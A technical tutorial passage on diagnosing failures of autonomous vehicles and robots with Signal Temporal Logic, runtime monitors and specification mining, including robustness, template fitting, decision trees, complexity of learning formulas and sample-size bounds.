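# Diagnosing failures of autonomous systems with specification mining and property monitoring

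## What specifications, monitors and mined rules are

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Engineers test these machines by running them many times, in simulation and in the field. Each run produces a trace, which is a record of speed, position, distance and other logged values at each moment. A specification, or property, is a statement precise enough that every trace either satisfies or violates it. A test campaign soon produces more traces than anyone can look through, so engineers use a program called a monitor to read the traces and report whether a property holds.

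A person can write a property, or a program can infer one from recorded traces, a process called specification mining. Engineers use written and mined properties together to find the situations in which a system fails and describe what those situations have in common.

### A following distance, in words and as a formula

Take a car that must follow another at a distance of 5 to 15 metres. In words, the property is that at every moment of the run the distance d between the two cars is at least 5 metres and at most 15. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for statements of this kind about quantities that vary over time. It goes back to Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. In STL the property reads

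G (d ≥ 5 ∧ d ≤ 15)

The comparisons d ≥ 5 and d ≤ 15 are predicates, each true or false at any moment. The sign ∧ means "and". The letter G (for "globally") means "always", and a subscript can restrict it to a time interval, so G[0,60] covers only the first minute.

Two more operators, F and U, handle time. F means "eventually", so F[0,5] (d ≥ 5) holds now if the distance d is at least 5 metres at some point in the next five seconds. U means "until", so (v ≤ 10) U (d ≥ 8) holds if the distance reaches 8 metres at some point and the speed v stays at or below 10 metres per second up to then. A run in which the distance never reaches 8 metres violates this formula, however slowly the car goes. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) uses "until" as the basic operator and defines the other two from it. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until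 φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

The operators can be nested, which gives the logic most of its expressive power. Maler and Ničković give an example from electronic circuits. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second requirement has an "always" inside an "eventually" inside an "always". Nesting also allows a more lenient rule for the car, G (d < 5 → F[0,2] d ≥ 5), which lets the gap fall below 5 metres if it recovers within two seconds. The right choice between the strict and lenient rules depends on the car's brakes and passengers, and can't be determined from the logic alone.

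Older temporal logics describe sequences of true and false states and cannot express a number such as 5 metres. According to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025), this is why researchers in control and robotics prefer STL. Current driving benchmarks also use STL. For example, *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 objectives for automated driving and formalizes many of them in STL. Its clearance rule, that the distance to every vehicle in front must always exceed a threshold, has nearly the same form as the lower half of the formula above.

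### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict discards information that engineers want. A follower that dips to 4.99 metres violates the property, and so does one that hits the bumper ahead. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that signals carry noise, that models only approximate nature, and that constants in a formula are often guesses, so a marginal violation may vanish after a small correction. Building on a definition by Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, they attach a number to each pair of trace and formula. This number is the robustness. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it, and its size tells by how much. The computation starts at the predicates and works outwards:

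| Part of the formula | Its robustness at a given moment |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 5 | d − 5 |
| d ≤ 15 | 15 − d |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always φ | the smallest value that φ takes over the time interval |
| eventually φ | the largest value that φ takes over the time interval |

Suppose a trace holds four samples of the distance, 10, 8, 6 and 7 metres.

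| d | d − 5 | 15 − d | "and": the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry of the last column, so the robustness of the trace is 1. If the 6 were a 4, the third row would be 4, −1, 11, −1. The smallest entry of the last column would then be −1, and the trace would violate the property by one metre.

Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas that the verdict stays the same if the quantity behind each predicate shifts by less than the robustness at every moment. Here the value 1 means that measurement errors of less than a metre cannot turn the satisfied property into a violated one. Errors that small also cannot make the trace with the 4 in it satisfy the property. A robustness of exactly 0 does not determine the verdict, since a car at exactly 5 metres satisfies d ≥ 5 but violates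 d > 5. The theorem covers only errors in the recorded values of this trace, not what the car would do on another day.

Because the robustness of an "always" property depends only on the worst moment, a run that stays at 6 metres throughout has the same robustness as the run above, which came that close once. Chang and colleagues met the same issue in scoring clearance. By default they use the largest shortfall along the run, and as an alternative they add up all the shortfalls. (Their scores have the opposite sign to robustness, so positive means violated.) With a threshold of 5 metres, a run of 10, 4, 10, 10 has a largest shortfall of 1 and a total of 1, while a run of 10, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 has a largest shortfall of 0.5 and a total of 1.5. The first run is worse by the default score, and the second is worse by the sum. Whoever chooses the score therefore has to decide what makes one bad run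 worse than another.

Robustness also doesn't measure how much delay a trace can tolerate, a limitation Donzé and Maler describe themselves. Suppose the follower must close to 6.5 metres or less at some point in the four samples, F (d ≤ 6.5). The traces 10, 8, 6, 7 and 10, 8, 7, 6 both have robustness 0.5, but the second meets the requirement only at the last permitted sample. If it were delayed by one sample, it would become 10, 10, 8, 7 and its robustness would fall to −0.5. For such cases, Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

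### Checking, mining what is normal, mining what precedes failure

It is easy to run together three tasks that need different inputs and go wrong in different ways.

In checking, a person supplies the formula and a monitor evaluates it on a trace. Some monitors work while the robot runs and can switch it into a recovery mode when it violates a safety constraint, while others check the logs afterwards (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024, *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*). In both cases, the verdict applies only to the runs that took place and the values that were recorded. If the follower's sensor overestimates the gap by 2 metres, the log shows 6 metres when the true distance was 4, and the monitor passes the run. A simulator can supply the true distance, but it is often unavailable for a car on the road.

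Mining normal behaviour works in the opposite direction, taking traces as input and producing a formula. In the simplest case, the user supplies a template, which is a formula with a number left open, such as G (d ≥ p) with p unknown. On the trace 10, 8, 6, 7, the formula is true for every p up to 6, so the tightest choice is 6. The mined rule "always at least 6 metres" describes what the car did, though nobody required 6 metres. If the inputs also include the trace with the 4, the tightest rule that fits both traces is d ≥ 4, which doesn't flag the violation. This kind of mining can infer what the system should do only from what it did.

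Mining the conditions of failure first requires a written property to sort the runs into failed and satisfactory ones. The mining program then searches for a second formula, about the surroundings, that separates the two groups. Bathie and colleagues state the general problem, for a logic without real-valued signals, as finding the smallest formula that is satisfied by every trace in a positive set and by none in a negative set. For the car that follows another, the mined formula might be "the road is wet and the lead car brakes hard". Its negation would serve as an environment assumption, a condition on the surroundings under which engineers expect the car to keep its distance.

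In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) discuss TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to estimate from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the runway centreline. A possible property is that the deviation should not exceed 2.5 metres for more than 10 time steps. They want to learn conditions based on weather, time of day, skid marks and similar features, which the aircraft must be able to measure in operation. The written property sorts runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, so an error in the property carries over into the learned condition. An unlucky choice of runs can add further errors.

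### Why anyone mines specifications

Bathie and colleagues credit Ammons, Bodík and Larus with coining the term "specification mining" in *Mining Specifications* (2002). Ammons, Bodík and Larus recorded how working programs called a software library and condensed the frequent sequences of calls into a state machine that other tools could use to check programs. Bathie and colleagues name Wegbreit and Caplain as forerunners who, in the 1970s, proposed ways to generate properties of code automatically.

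Ammons and colleagues wanted to mine specifications because programmers had been reluctant to write formal ones, and robotics has the same shortage. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues draw on ten years of robustness testing at Carnegie Mellon University, in which their team fed unexpected inputs to more than 25 autonomy systems. (This use of "robustness" is unrelated to the STL number.) For most of those systems, the design documents contained no testable safety specification. Among the mature proprietary systems, only an unmanned ground vehicle platform they call System A had a concrete one. The team found 27 distinct bugs in System A, 22 of them only because a checker compared the runs with safety properties, and a test that looked for software crashes would have missed those 22.

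That figure shows how much a tester can overlook without a property to check, but it does not estimate how often such vehicles fail in service. It comes from one vehicle, whose name is confidential, and the testers had deliberately corrupted its internal messages. Another case in the same paper suggests that the overlooked bugs matter. Checks on System E, an assistance robot, revealed that it could collide with itself. The development team did not fix the fault, and the robot later collided with itself in use, damaging its gripper beyond repair.

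Where no specification existed, Zizyte and colleagues took speed limits from the public documentation. For message timing, they suggest flagging any gap longer than, for example, three times the longest gap in normal runs. This is specification mining by hand, in which the tester fills in a template with one number from the traces. It worked at least once on System A, where violations of an estimated timing limit led the testers to potential infinite loops in the code.

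Torfah and colleagues hold that the requirements on an autonomous system are typically well understood and easy to formalize, and that the unknown part is the set of surroundings in which the system will meet them. A speed limit, for example, is easy to write as a formula, though Zizyte and colleagues show that many teams had not written it. Some requirements are harder to formalize. A 2026 survey of robot testing, *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, notes that several different responses to a situation may all be correct, which makes it hard to say in advance what counts as an error. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for the automated repair of robot software, says that nobody could measure such repair before because there was no ready-made standard of correct behaviour.

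Components that learn from data widen the gap. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers often choose machine learning exactly where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) had trouble finding suitable conditions to check at run time, partly because the link between a model's confidence and its correctness is unclear. Because specifications for such components are hard to write, a mined rule may be the only candidate, but it may be false. Gabel and Su stress in *Testing Mined Specifications* that mining generalizes from observations and that existing tools commonly produce false specifications along with true ones. Ammons and colleagues already left it to a person to inspect the mined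 specifications.

### Unusual runs, failed runs and failure-prone scenarios

Ammons and colleagues assumed that common behaviour is often correct, so their tool removed rarely used steps from the rules it learned. This assumption is reasonable for software that has already passed many tests. However, a rule mined from ordinary runs detects unusual runs, which are not necessarily failures, because a run can differ from other runs without violating a stated property.

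Zizyte and colleagues found that a drone running ArduPilot exceeded its speed limit in a normal run, with no corrupted input. The drone kept each of its two horizontal speed components below the limit, but its actual speed was higher than either component. For example, components of 8 and 8 metres per second combine to about 11.3, which breaks a limit of 10. A program that mined a speed rule from such flights would have accepted the excess speed as normal.

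Chang and colleagues describe an example of the reverse case, in which a Waymo vehicle swerved into the next lane, and nearly into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen into the road in front of it. Ordinary drives rarely include such a swerve, so a rule mined from them would probably flag it, even though it avoided a collision. The run violated a lane-keeping property but satisfied a no-collision property, and Chang and colleagues rank their rules by priority because of such conflicts.

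A failed run also differs from a failure-prone scenario. A scenario is a description from which a simulator can produce many concrete runs. An example by Chang and colleagues, written in the scenario description language Scenic, places two cars at a four-way intersection and draws the other car's target speed from the range 7 to 10 and the distance at which the tested car starts braking from the range 10 to 20. If 150 of 200 runs violate the property, the scenario itself is failure-prone, whereas a single violation leaves one failed run to explain. Engineers usually call a scenario challenging if the system violates the property or comes close to violating it. Robustness measures how close the system comes, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

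The share of runs that fail depends on the ranges and probabilities in the description. In the runway program that Torfah and colleagues use for TaxiNet, for example, it rains in a third of the runs because the program gives rain that probability, regardless of the airport's climate. A failure rate from such a program can be used to predict failures in real taxiing only if the program's probabilities match real conditions.

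### What counts as a diagnosis

The earlier trace 10, 8, 4, 7 violates the following-distance property, and an engineer who asks why may want any of three answers.

One answer is the part of the trace where the violation occurred. Here, the third sample violated the predicate d ≥ 5, and the upper limit of 15 metres played no role. A program can work this out from the formula and the trace alone. Another answer is the component at fault. Perhaps the perception software reported 6 metres when the gap was 4, or perhaps it reported the gap correctly and the brakes responded late. The log would contain the same four distances in either case, so telling the two apart requires signals from inside the car. The third answer is an outside condition, for example that the failures cluster on wet roads, and finding such a pattern requires many runs.

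All three diagnoses can be true of the same failure. On a wet road, for example, reflections mislead the camera, the software overestimates the gap, and the third sample falls short. But the diagnoses lead to different repairs. An operator who knows about the wet road can keep the car in the garage when it rains, and an engineer who knows about the camera can fix it. Bartocci and colleagues list fault localization and failure explanation among the uses of mined STL formulas. The conditions that Torfah and colleagues learn for TaxiNet are diagnoses by outside condition.

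A link between an outside condition and failures is at first only a correlation. The runway program allows rain only under three of its six cloud types, so a learned rule that attributes failures to those clouds could fit many failures that the rain caused. Getting from a part of the trace to the responsible component also takes further work. In System A, the checker could report only that a message came late, and the testers had to trace the problem to the loops in the code themselves.

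## How rules are mined from recorded runs, and what the mathematics guarantees

### Filling in a template

A parameter is a number that a template leaves open, such as c in G (d ≥ c), where d is again the distance to the car ahead. A run's validity domain is the set of values of c that make the formula true of that run. If the smallest distance in a run was 6.2 metres, its validity domain is c ≤ 6.2.

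Suppose an engineer has three runs with smallest distances of 6.2, 5.4 and 7.1 metres, and later adds a fourth with 4.0.

| Run | Smallest distance | Validity domain | Values that fit all runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | c ≤ 6.2 | c ≤ 6.2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | c ≤ 5.4 | c ≤ 5.4 |
| 3 | 7.1 | c ≤ 7.1 | c ≤ 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | c ≤ 4.0 | c ≤ 4.0 |

After three runs, the largest value that fits them all is 5.4, so the tightest rule is "always at least 5.4 metres". The fourth run lowers the value to 4.0. If the car must keep at least 5 metres, the mined rule now permits a failure. Adding even a thousand good runs would leave the value at 4.0, because the smallest distance in the whole set determines it.

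A label helps more. If the engineer marks the fourth run as failed, the rule has to reject it, so c must be above 4.0 and no higher than 5.4. The required 5 metres lies in this range, but so do 4.1 and 5.3, and the four runs give no reason to prefer any of these values.

Bartocci and colleagues also describe a method for unlabelled runs. It assumes that abnormal runs are rare and look clearly different from normal ones, and it lets the rule reject a few runs if that separates them well from the rest. On the four runs above, such a program might reject the run at 4.0 and keep the rule at 5.4. If every car in a fleet tailgates, it would mine a rule that accepts tailgating as normal.

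Parameters can also stand for times. Suppose a signal x climbs steadily from 0 to 4 in two seconds, falls back to 0 at second 4, and afterwards never exceeds 2. The template G[0,p] (x > 2) means that x stays above 2 for the next p seconds. Since x is above 2 only between seconds 1 and 3, the template holds at a moment t in that span for every p smaller than 3 − t. At second 1.5, for instance, p can be anything below 1.5, and at second 0 no value of p works. (The signal is an example from Bartocci and colleagues, but the domain they print for it belongs to the opposite template, "x below 2".)

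A program can compute such domains exactly. Each straight piece of the signal gives a linear inequality, and each "always" or "eventually" adds a condition of the form "for all moments" or "for some moment", which a solver must eliminate. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so in practice programs often approximate the domain by trial and error.

### Searching with a monitor

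The approximation needs only an ordinary monitor. The program picks a value for c, puts it into the template and lets the monitor check the runs. With the first three runs and a starting range from 0 to 20 metres, the search goes like this:

| Value of c | Do all three runs satisfy the rule? | Remaining range for the largest c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | yes | 5 to 10 |
| 7.5 | no | 5 to 7.5 |
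| 6.25 | no | 5 to 6.25 |
| 5.625 | no | 5 to 5.625 |
| 5.3125 | yes | 5.3125 to 5.625 |

Each check halves the range, so after ten checks it is about 2 centimetres wide. One check can rule out half the range because the template is monotonic in c, meaning that lowering c never makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the runs violate the rule at 10 metres, they also violate it at 11 and at 19.

When a template has two parameters, testing one pair of values also decides the result for a whole rectangle of other pairs. For example, the template G[0,τ] (d ≥ c) means "for the first τ seconds the distance is at least c". A run with distances of 10, 8, 6 and 7 metres, sampled once a second, satisfies it at τ = 1 and c = 8, and therefore at every pair in which both numbers are the same or smaller. The run violates it at τ = 2 and c = 7, and therefore at every pair in which both are the same or larger.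 The program keeps testing pairs until the undecided area is smaller than a limit set by the user.

Some templates are not monotonic, such as "the gap in front is above p and the gap behind is below p". Raising p makes the first half harder to satisfy and the second half easier, so a check at one value implies nothing about the others. Giving each gap its own parameter restores monotonicity. Where no such change is possible, the program has to use a general optimization method, such as simulated annealing.

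### Learning from good runs only

Engineers often have many recordings of normal operation and few or none of failures. A rule learned from these positive examples can fit them all and still be too loose. The three good runs satisfy "always at least 5.4 metres", but they also satisfy "always at least 1 metre" and "always at least 0 metres", so a program that only looks for a rule consistent with the runs could return any of these. This problem is called over-generalization, and it causes a monitor to miss violations.

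With one parameter, the remedy is to take the value at the edge of the validity domain, here 5.4. With several parameters, the edge contains many points. In the two-parameter example above, the run satisfies both "at least 8 metres for the first second" and "at least 6 metres for the first three seconds". Neither rule is stricter than the other, so someone has to decide whether a longer period or a larger distance matters more.

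TeLEx, a tool by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, uses a measure of tightness to choose a formula's numbers automatically. As Bartocci and colleagues explain it, a run satisfies a formula ε-tightly if it would violate the formula once one of the numbers changed by ε. The rule "at least 5.35 metres" is tight for ε = 0.1 on the three runs, since the run at 5.4 violates "at least 5.45". The rule "at least 1 metre" is not tight, since all three runs also satisfy "at least 1.1".

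One way to find a tight rule is to choose the parameter values that make the robustness as small as possible without making it negative. This is easy for a single threshold, where the robustness of the three runs together is 5.4 − c, but difficult for longer formulas. Their robustness is built from minima and maxima, which have kinks where the fast optimization methods that follow a slope fail. TeLEx replaces the minima and maxima with smooth functions. The smoothed value still has the correct sign, so a violated formula can't be counted as satisfied.

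A tight rule carries the opposite risk, false alarms. If the next good run comes within 5.3 metres, it violates the rule mined from the first three. If the runs are independent, conditions stay the same and no two runs have exactly the same minimum distance, each of the four runs is equally likely to have the lowest, so the chance that the new run sets a new low is one in four. After n runs the chance is 1/(n + 1), so it takes 100 runs to bring it below 1%. An engineer with only a handful of runs might reasonably set the threshold a little below the tightest value.

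Tightness also can't make up for an unsuitable template. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) tested TeLEx on 20 trajectories through a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle. The templates had to be written by hand, and the paper tried three: upper and lower bounds on one coordinate, a rectangle, and two rectangles with a learned time of switching between them. Any rectangle that contains paths on both sides of the obstacle also contains the obstacle, so even a tight rule of this kind accepts a robot that drives into it. A correct rule would need an "or" (left of the obstacle or right of it), which none of the three templates had.

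### Mining the shape of the rule with decision trees

If nobody knows a rule's shape in advance, the program has to find the shape as well as the numbers. Of the 14 papers since 2020 that Fan and Kong review in *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining*, their table lists nine as taking this template-free approach. It lists 11 as needing labelled runs and only two as active, meaning that the program can request new runs instead of working with a fixed set.

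Decision trees are a common choice. They sort runs by a series of yes-or-no questions, each of them a small STL formula such as "eventually the speed is at least s". Our example uses six runs in which the car ahead braked at some point. Each run is described by the car's own top speed v, in metres per second, and the hardest braking b of the car ahead, in metres per second squared.

| Run | Highest v | Highest b | Outcome |
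|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | kept its distance |
| 2 | 28 | 3 | kept its distance |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | kept its distance |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | kept its distance |
| 5 | 22 | 7 | failed |
| 6 | 27 | 8 | failed |

The program tries every allowed question with every threshold and keeps the combination that best separates failed runs from the others. Every braking threshold misclassifies at least two runs. A speed threshold between 14 and 22 separates runs 2, 5 and 6 from runs 1, 3 and 4, misclassifying only run 2. Within that interval, the method that Bartocci and colleagues describe uses robustness to place the boundary as far as possible from both groups, which here gives 18.

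The program then repeats the procedure on each side. Runs 1, 3 and 4 all kept their distance, so that branch is finished. Among runs 2, 5 and 6, the question "eventually b is at least 5" separates the two failures from the remaining run. Reading the tree from top to bottom gives a formula for failure:

F (v ≥ 18) ∧ F (b ≥ 5)

In words, the car reached 18 metres per second at some point, and the car ahead braked hard at some point. The two need not coincide, so a car that was fast at the start of the run and slow when the other one braked also satisfies the formula. The formula F (v ≥ 18 ∧ b ≥ 5) would require both at the same time, but this method cannot produce it, because a tree can only combine complete questions and each question here concerns one signal.

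The procedure can also keep splitting until every run has its own branch, which produces a tree that merely memorizes its data. A common remedy is to build a sequence of progressively smaller trees and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on runs set aside for this purpose.

### Mining by enumeration

Another approach is to try all formulas in order of size, measured by the number of operators and basic statements, so that the first formula that fits is also the shortest. The method is easiest to see in Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), the older logic of true and false states, in which a trace is a sequence of letters. Besides F and G, LTL has the operator X, "at the next step".

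*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives a small example in which the formula must be true of the trace ab and false of the trace aab. For each formula, the program records a 1 at every position in each trace where the formula holds and a 0 where it doesn't, and only the first digit for a trace determines whether the formula is true of that trace.

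| Formula | On ab | On aab | Separates the traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 110 | no, true of both |
| b | 01 | 001 | no, false of both |
| X a | 00 | 100 | no, true of the wrong one |
| F a | 10 | 110 | no, true of both |
| G a | 00 | 000 | no, false of both |
| X b | 10 | 010 | yes |

The answer is X b, "the second letter is b". The table also shows two ways to save work. First, the row for X b is the row for b shifted one place to the left, so the program can compute it without reading the traces again. Second, the rows for a and F a are identical, so replacing F a with a in a larger formula doesn't change the result on these two traces. The program therefore drops F a and everything it would have built from it. The two formulas have different meanings, since the trace ba satisfies F a but not a, but no trace in the sample distinguishes them, so the program chooses between them for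 convenience.

For real-valued signals, a similar program enumerates templates and searches for the best numbers to put in each one. Bartocci and colleagues describe a version that stops at the first template whose share of misclassified runs is below a limit the user sets. This version skips any template whose robustness values on sample runs match those of an earlier template.

### Why short rules are hard to find

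Finding some formula that separates two sets of traces is trivial. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026) point out in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* that, for LTL, one can describe each positive trace completely and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting formula is correct on the sample but useless on any other trace. The interesting problem is finding a short formula, which is computationally hard.

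Mascle and colleagues reduce a known hard problem, the hitting set problem, to it. Given several sets, the task is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. Take the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Write each set as a trace of four letters, with the letter aᵢ in place i if the set contains i, and b otherwise:

- a₁ a₂ b b
- b a₂ a₃ b
- b b a₃ a₄

The formula must be true of these three traces and false of b b b b. The shortest solutions have the form F (a₂ ∨ a₃), "at some point a₂ or a₃ occurs", and the elements 2 and 3 form a smallest hitting set. So a program that always found the shortest formula quickly would also solve the hitting set problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do for large inputs. In diagnosis, if each trace is a failed run and each letter aᵢ is a suspicious event, the shortest formula contains the fewest events that account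 for all the failures.

This construction uses more letters as the sets grow, but Mascle and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even without that growth. With F, G, X, "and" and "or" available, it is NP-complete for two or three letters, like the hitting set problem. It becomes easy only if the permitted operators include none of four pairs: X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", and G with "or". Accepting a formula that may not be the shortest helps in some cases. With only X and "and", a fast algorithm guarantees a formula at most three times as long as necessary.

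*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) includes "until" and lets several statements be true at the same moment, as in a robot's log. It shows that the difficulty comes from operators that join two formulas, such as "and", "or" and "until". Learning is NP-complete when a formula may contain any number of these operators, whichever of them are allowed, but learning LTL formulas takes only polynomial time when their number is limited in advance. This supports the use of templates, which set such a limit.

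These are worst-case results, and a miner can still be fast on ordinary inputs. But exhaustive search is practical only for small formulas. Mascle and colleagues show that there are at most (4s + 20)^k formulas up to size k over s letters. With three letters, this bound is about a million for size 4 and about a trillion for size 8.

### What recent tools do about it

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) introduced an early general approach, which translates the question of whether a formula of size k fits the example traces into a large propositional logic problem and passes it to a standard solver. This finds the shortest formula but can take exponential time. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) extends the idea in a tool called ATLAS, which also lets users add requirements on the formula itself.

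Bolt, the tool that Bathie and colleagues presented in 2025, enumerates all formulas up to roughly size 8. If none of them fits, it stops adding temporal operators and only joins the formulas it already has with "and" and "or". It then needs only one true-or-false value per trace instead of one per position, so it can search much larger formulas. If the search still fails, Bolt splits the traces into smaller groups, solves each and joins the results. This last step always finds a formula if the groups allow one, but the formula may not be short.

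Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 test problems with a limit of 60 seconds each. Scarlet, an earlier tool from *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (2021), solved 11,468. Scarlet did better on one family of problems, where the formula requires each of several events to happen at some point. It solved 1,304 of those 1,800 problems, and Bolt solved 1,082. The scores measure time and formula length on artificial traces. They don't measure how often a mined formula would hold on traces the tool had not seen.

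Bolt works on sequences without clock times. Ho and colleagues extend this kind of mining to Metric Interval Temporal Logic, whose operators carry time limits, as they do in STL. In their example, a scheduler starts and finishes two jobs in the same order in a good and a bad trace, but the first job takes 3.5 time units in the good trace and 12.5 in the bad one. No formula about order alone can separate the two traces. Their program finds a delay that differs, picks a whole number between the two values, and adds a true-or-false statement such as "this happened within 4 units". After adding enough of these statements, the program drops the clock times and passes the traces to an ordinary LTL tool, which is Bolt in their worked example.

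The method is proven to find a separating formula whenever one of a very broad class of timed machines could separate the traces. Any whole number from 4 to 12 works as the limit for separating these two traces, so the limit of 4 units is not the job's deadline. Similarly, any distance above 4.0 and up to 5.4 metres separated the failed run from the good ones.

More data of the right kind would narrow such a range, and some tools request it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far. The program constructs a trace on which two of these formulas disagree and asks a person whether the trace is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. Suppose a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The candidate "every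 pickup is followed by a delivery" agrees with many examples, but a trace with two pickups and then one delivery satisfies the candidate and breaks the intended rule.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. When it compared all remaining candidates, it identified every target, and for unrestricted traces it needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten traces it started with. The theoretical maximum is almost one question per candidate, and there were up to 5.1 million candidates. A program that knew the target answered every question correctly, and Roy and Huang limited the search to formulas at most one step larger than the target. Engineers will sometimes mislabel real traces. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a method for noisy labels, which looks for a formula that agrees with most of the examples instead of all.

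### How many runs a mined rule needs

A formula can separate every recorded success from every recorded failure and still be wrong. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) show this in *Mining Beyond the Bools* with a game in which a player must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding three holes. From two successful and two failed games, their program mined the rule "never move up". The rule fitted all four games, but a player controlled by it walked straight down into a hole. After this failed game was added as a fifth example, the program mined "avoid the first and second hole", and the player fell into the third. The next attempt produced the correct rule.

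Probability theory gives a number of runs that is enough to make such accidents unlikely. Let H be a finite set of |H| formulas, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Every run has a label, and a formula errs on a run if its verdict differs from the label. A formula is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of the runs the system produces over the long term.

A bad formula is right about one random run with a probability below 1 − ε. It is right about n independent runs with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad formulas, so the probability that any of them is right about all n runs is below |H| · e^(−εn). To push this below a small number δ, one needs

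n ≥ (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / ε

With that many runs, we can be confident at level 1 − δ that every formula in H that fits all of them is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future runs. For a million formulas, 1% error and 95% confidence, this takes (13.82 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,682 runs.

| Formulas in H | Error | Confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 201 | 1% | 95% | 830 |
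| a million | 1% | 95% | 1,682 |
| a million | 1% | 99% | 1,843 |
| a million | 0.1% | 95% | 16,812 |
| a trillion | 1% | 95% | 3,063 |

The row with 201 formulas uses the template G (d ≥ c), with c between 0 and 20 metres in steps of 10 centimetres. Some rounding of this kind is necessary because allowing c to be any real number would give infinitely many formulas, and the bound would not apply. The number of runs needed grows slowly with the size of the set, so a trillion formulas need less than twice as many runs as a million. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

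The bound also shows the problem with using a list of the positive traces as the rule. If N different traces are possible, there are 2^N such lists, each a different rule. The formula then gives more than 69 · N runs for 1% error, far more than the number of possible traces. Short formulas are few, so one that fits a lot of data deserves some trust.

The first row of the table applies to a single formula that someone has fixed before testing. Roy and Huang prove this case and use it as a final check. An engineer can mine a rule from any data, then freeze it and test it on 300 new runs. If the rule is right about all 300, it has the same guarantee that would otherwise take 1,682 runs. If it is wrong about one, the engineer may correct it but then needs new runs for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the rule.

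### When the bound applies

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so the runs must be independent. A thousand runs cut from ten long drives on the same afternoon are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent runs would. Runs that a search program selected because they came close to failure are also not a random sample.

Future runs must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A software update, a new city or a change of season can break this condition. Using the rule in a monitor that triggers emergency braking can also break it, because the braking changes how the car drives. For simulated runs, the error rate holds only for the chosen mix of conditions, such as the rain in the runway program.

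Finally, H must contain a formula that agrees with every label. If the labels are noisy or H is poorly chosen, H may not contain one. A more general bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the gap between a formula's error on the sample and its error in the long run. Keeping that gap to at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, for the same million formulas, requires about 87,500 runs.

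Even when all the conditions hold, an error of 1% may be the wrong target. If an engineer has recorded only good runs, a formula that accepts every run agrees with all of them, and the bound correctly gives it a low error on good runs. The bound limits false alarms but not missed violations. A similar problem arises when the recordings include both good and bad runs but failures are rare. If the car fails in one run out of 200, a rule that always predicts success is wrong in only 0.5% of runs, which is within the 1% target, but it misses every failure.

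Limiting the share of missed failures to 1% would require applying the bound to failed runs alone. This would take 1,682 independent failures, or about 336,000 runs at a rate of one failure per 200 runs.

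## What a monitor can decide while a run is still going on

A complete trace either satisfies a property or violates it. A monitor in a moving car has only the beginning of the trace, and whether the property holds may depend on what happens next.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, use a standard definition in which a monitor gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "false" if every possible continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. Every possible continuation counts, however unlikely, so a verdict of true or false is final.

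The property "the car never collides" can be written as G (d > 0), where d is the distance to the car ahead. Once d reaches 0, no continuation of the run can undo the collision, so the verdict is false. Until then, the car could still collide, so the verdict stays at "not yet known", even after a million kilometres without an accident. Properties that a finite trace can refute in this way are called safety properties.

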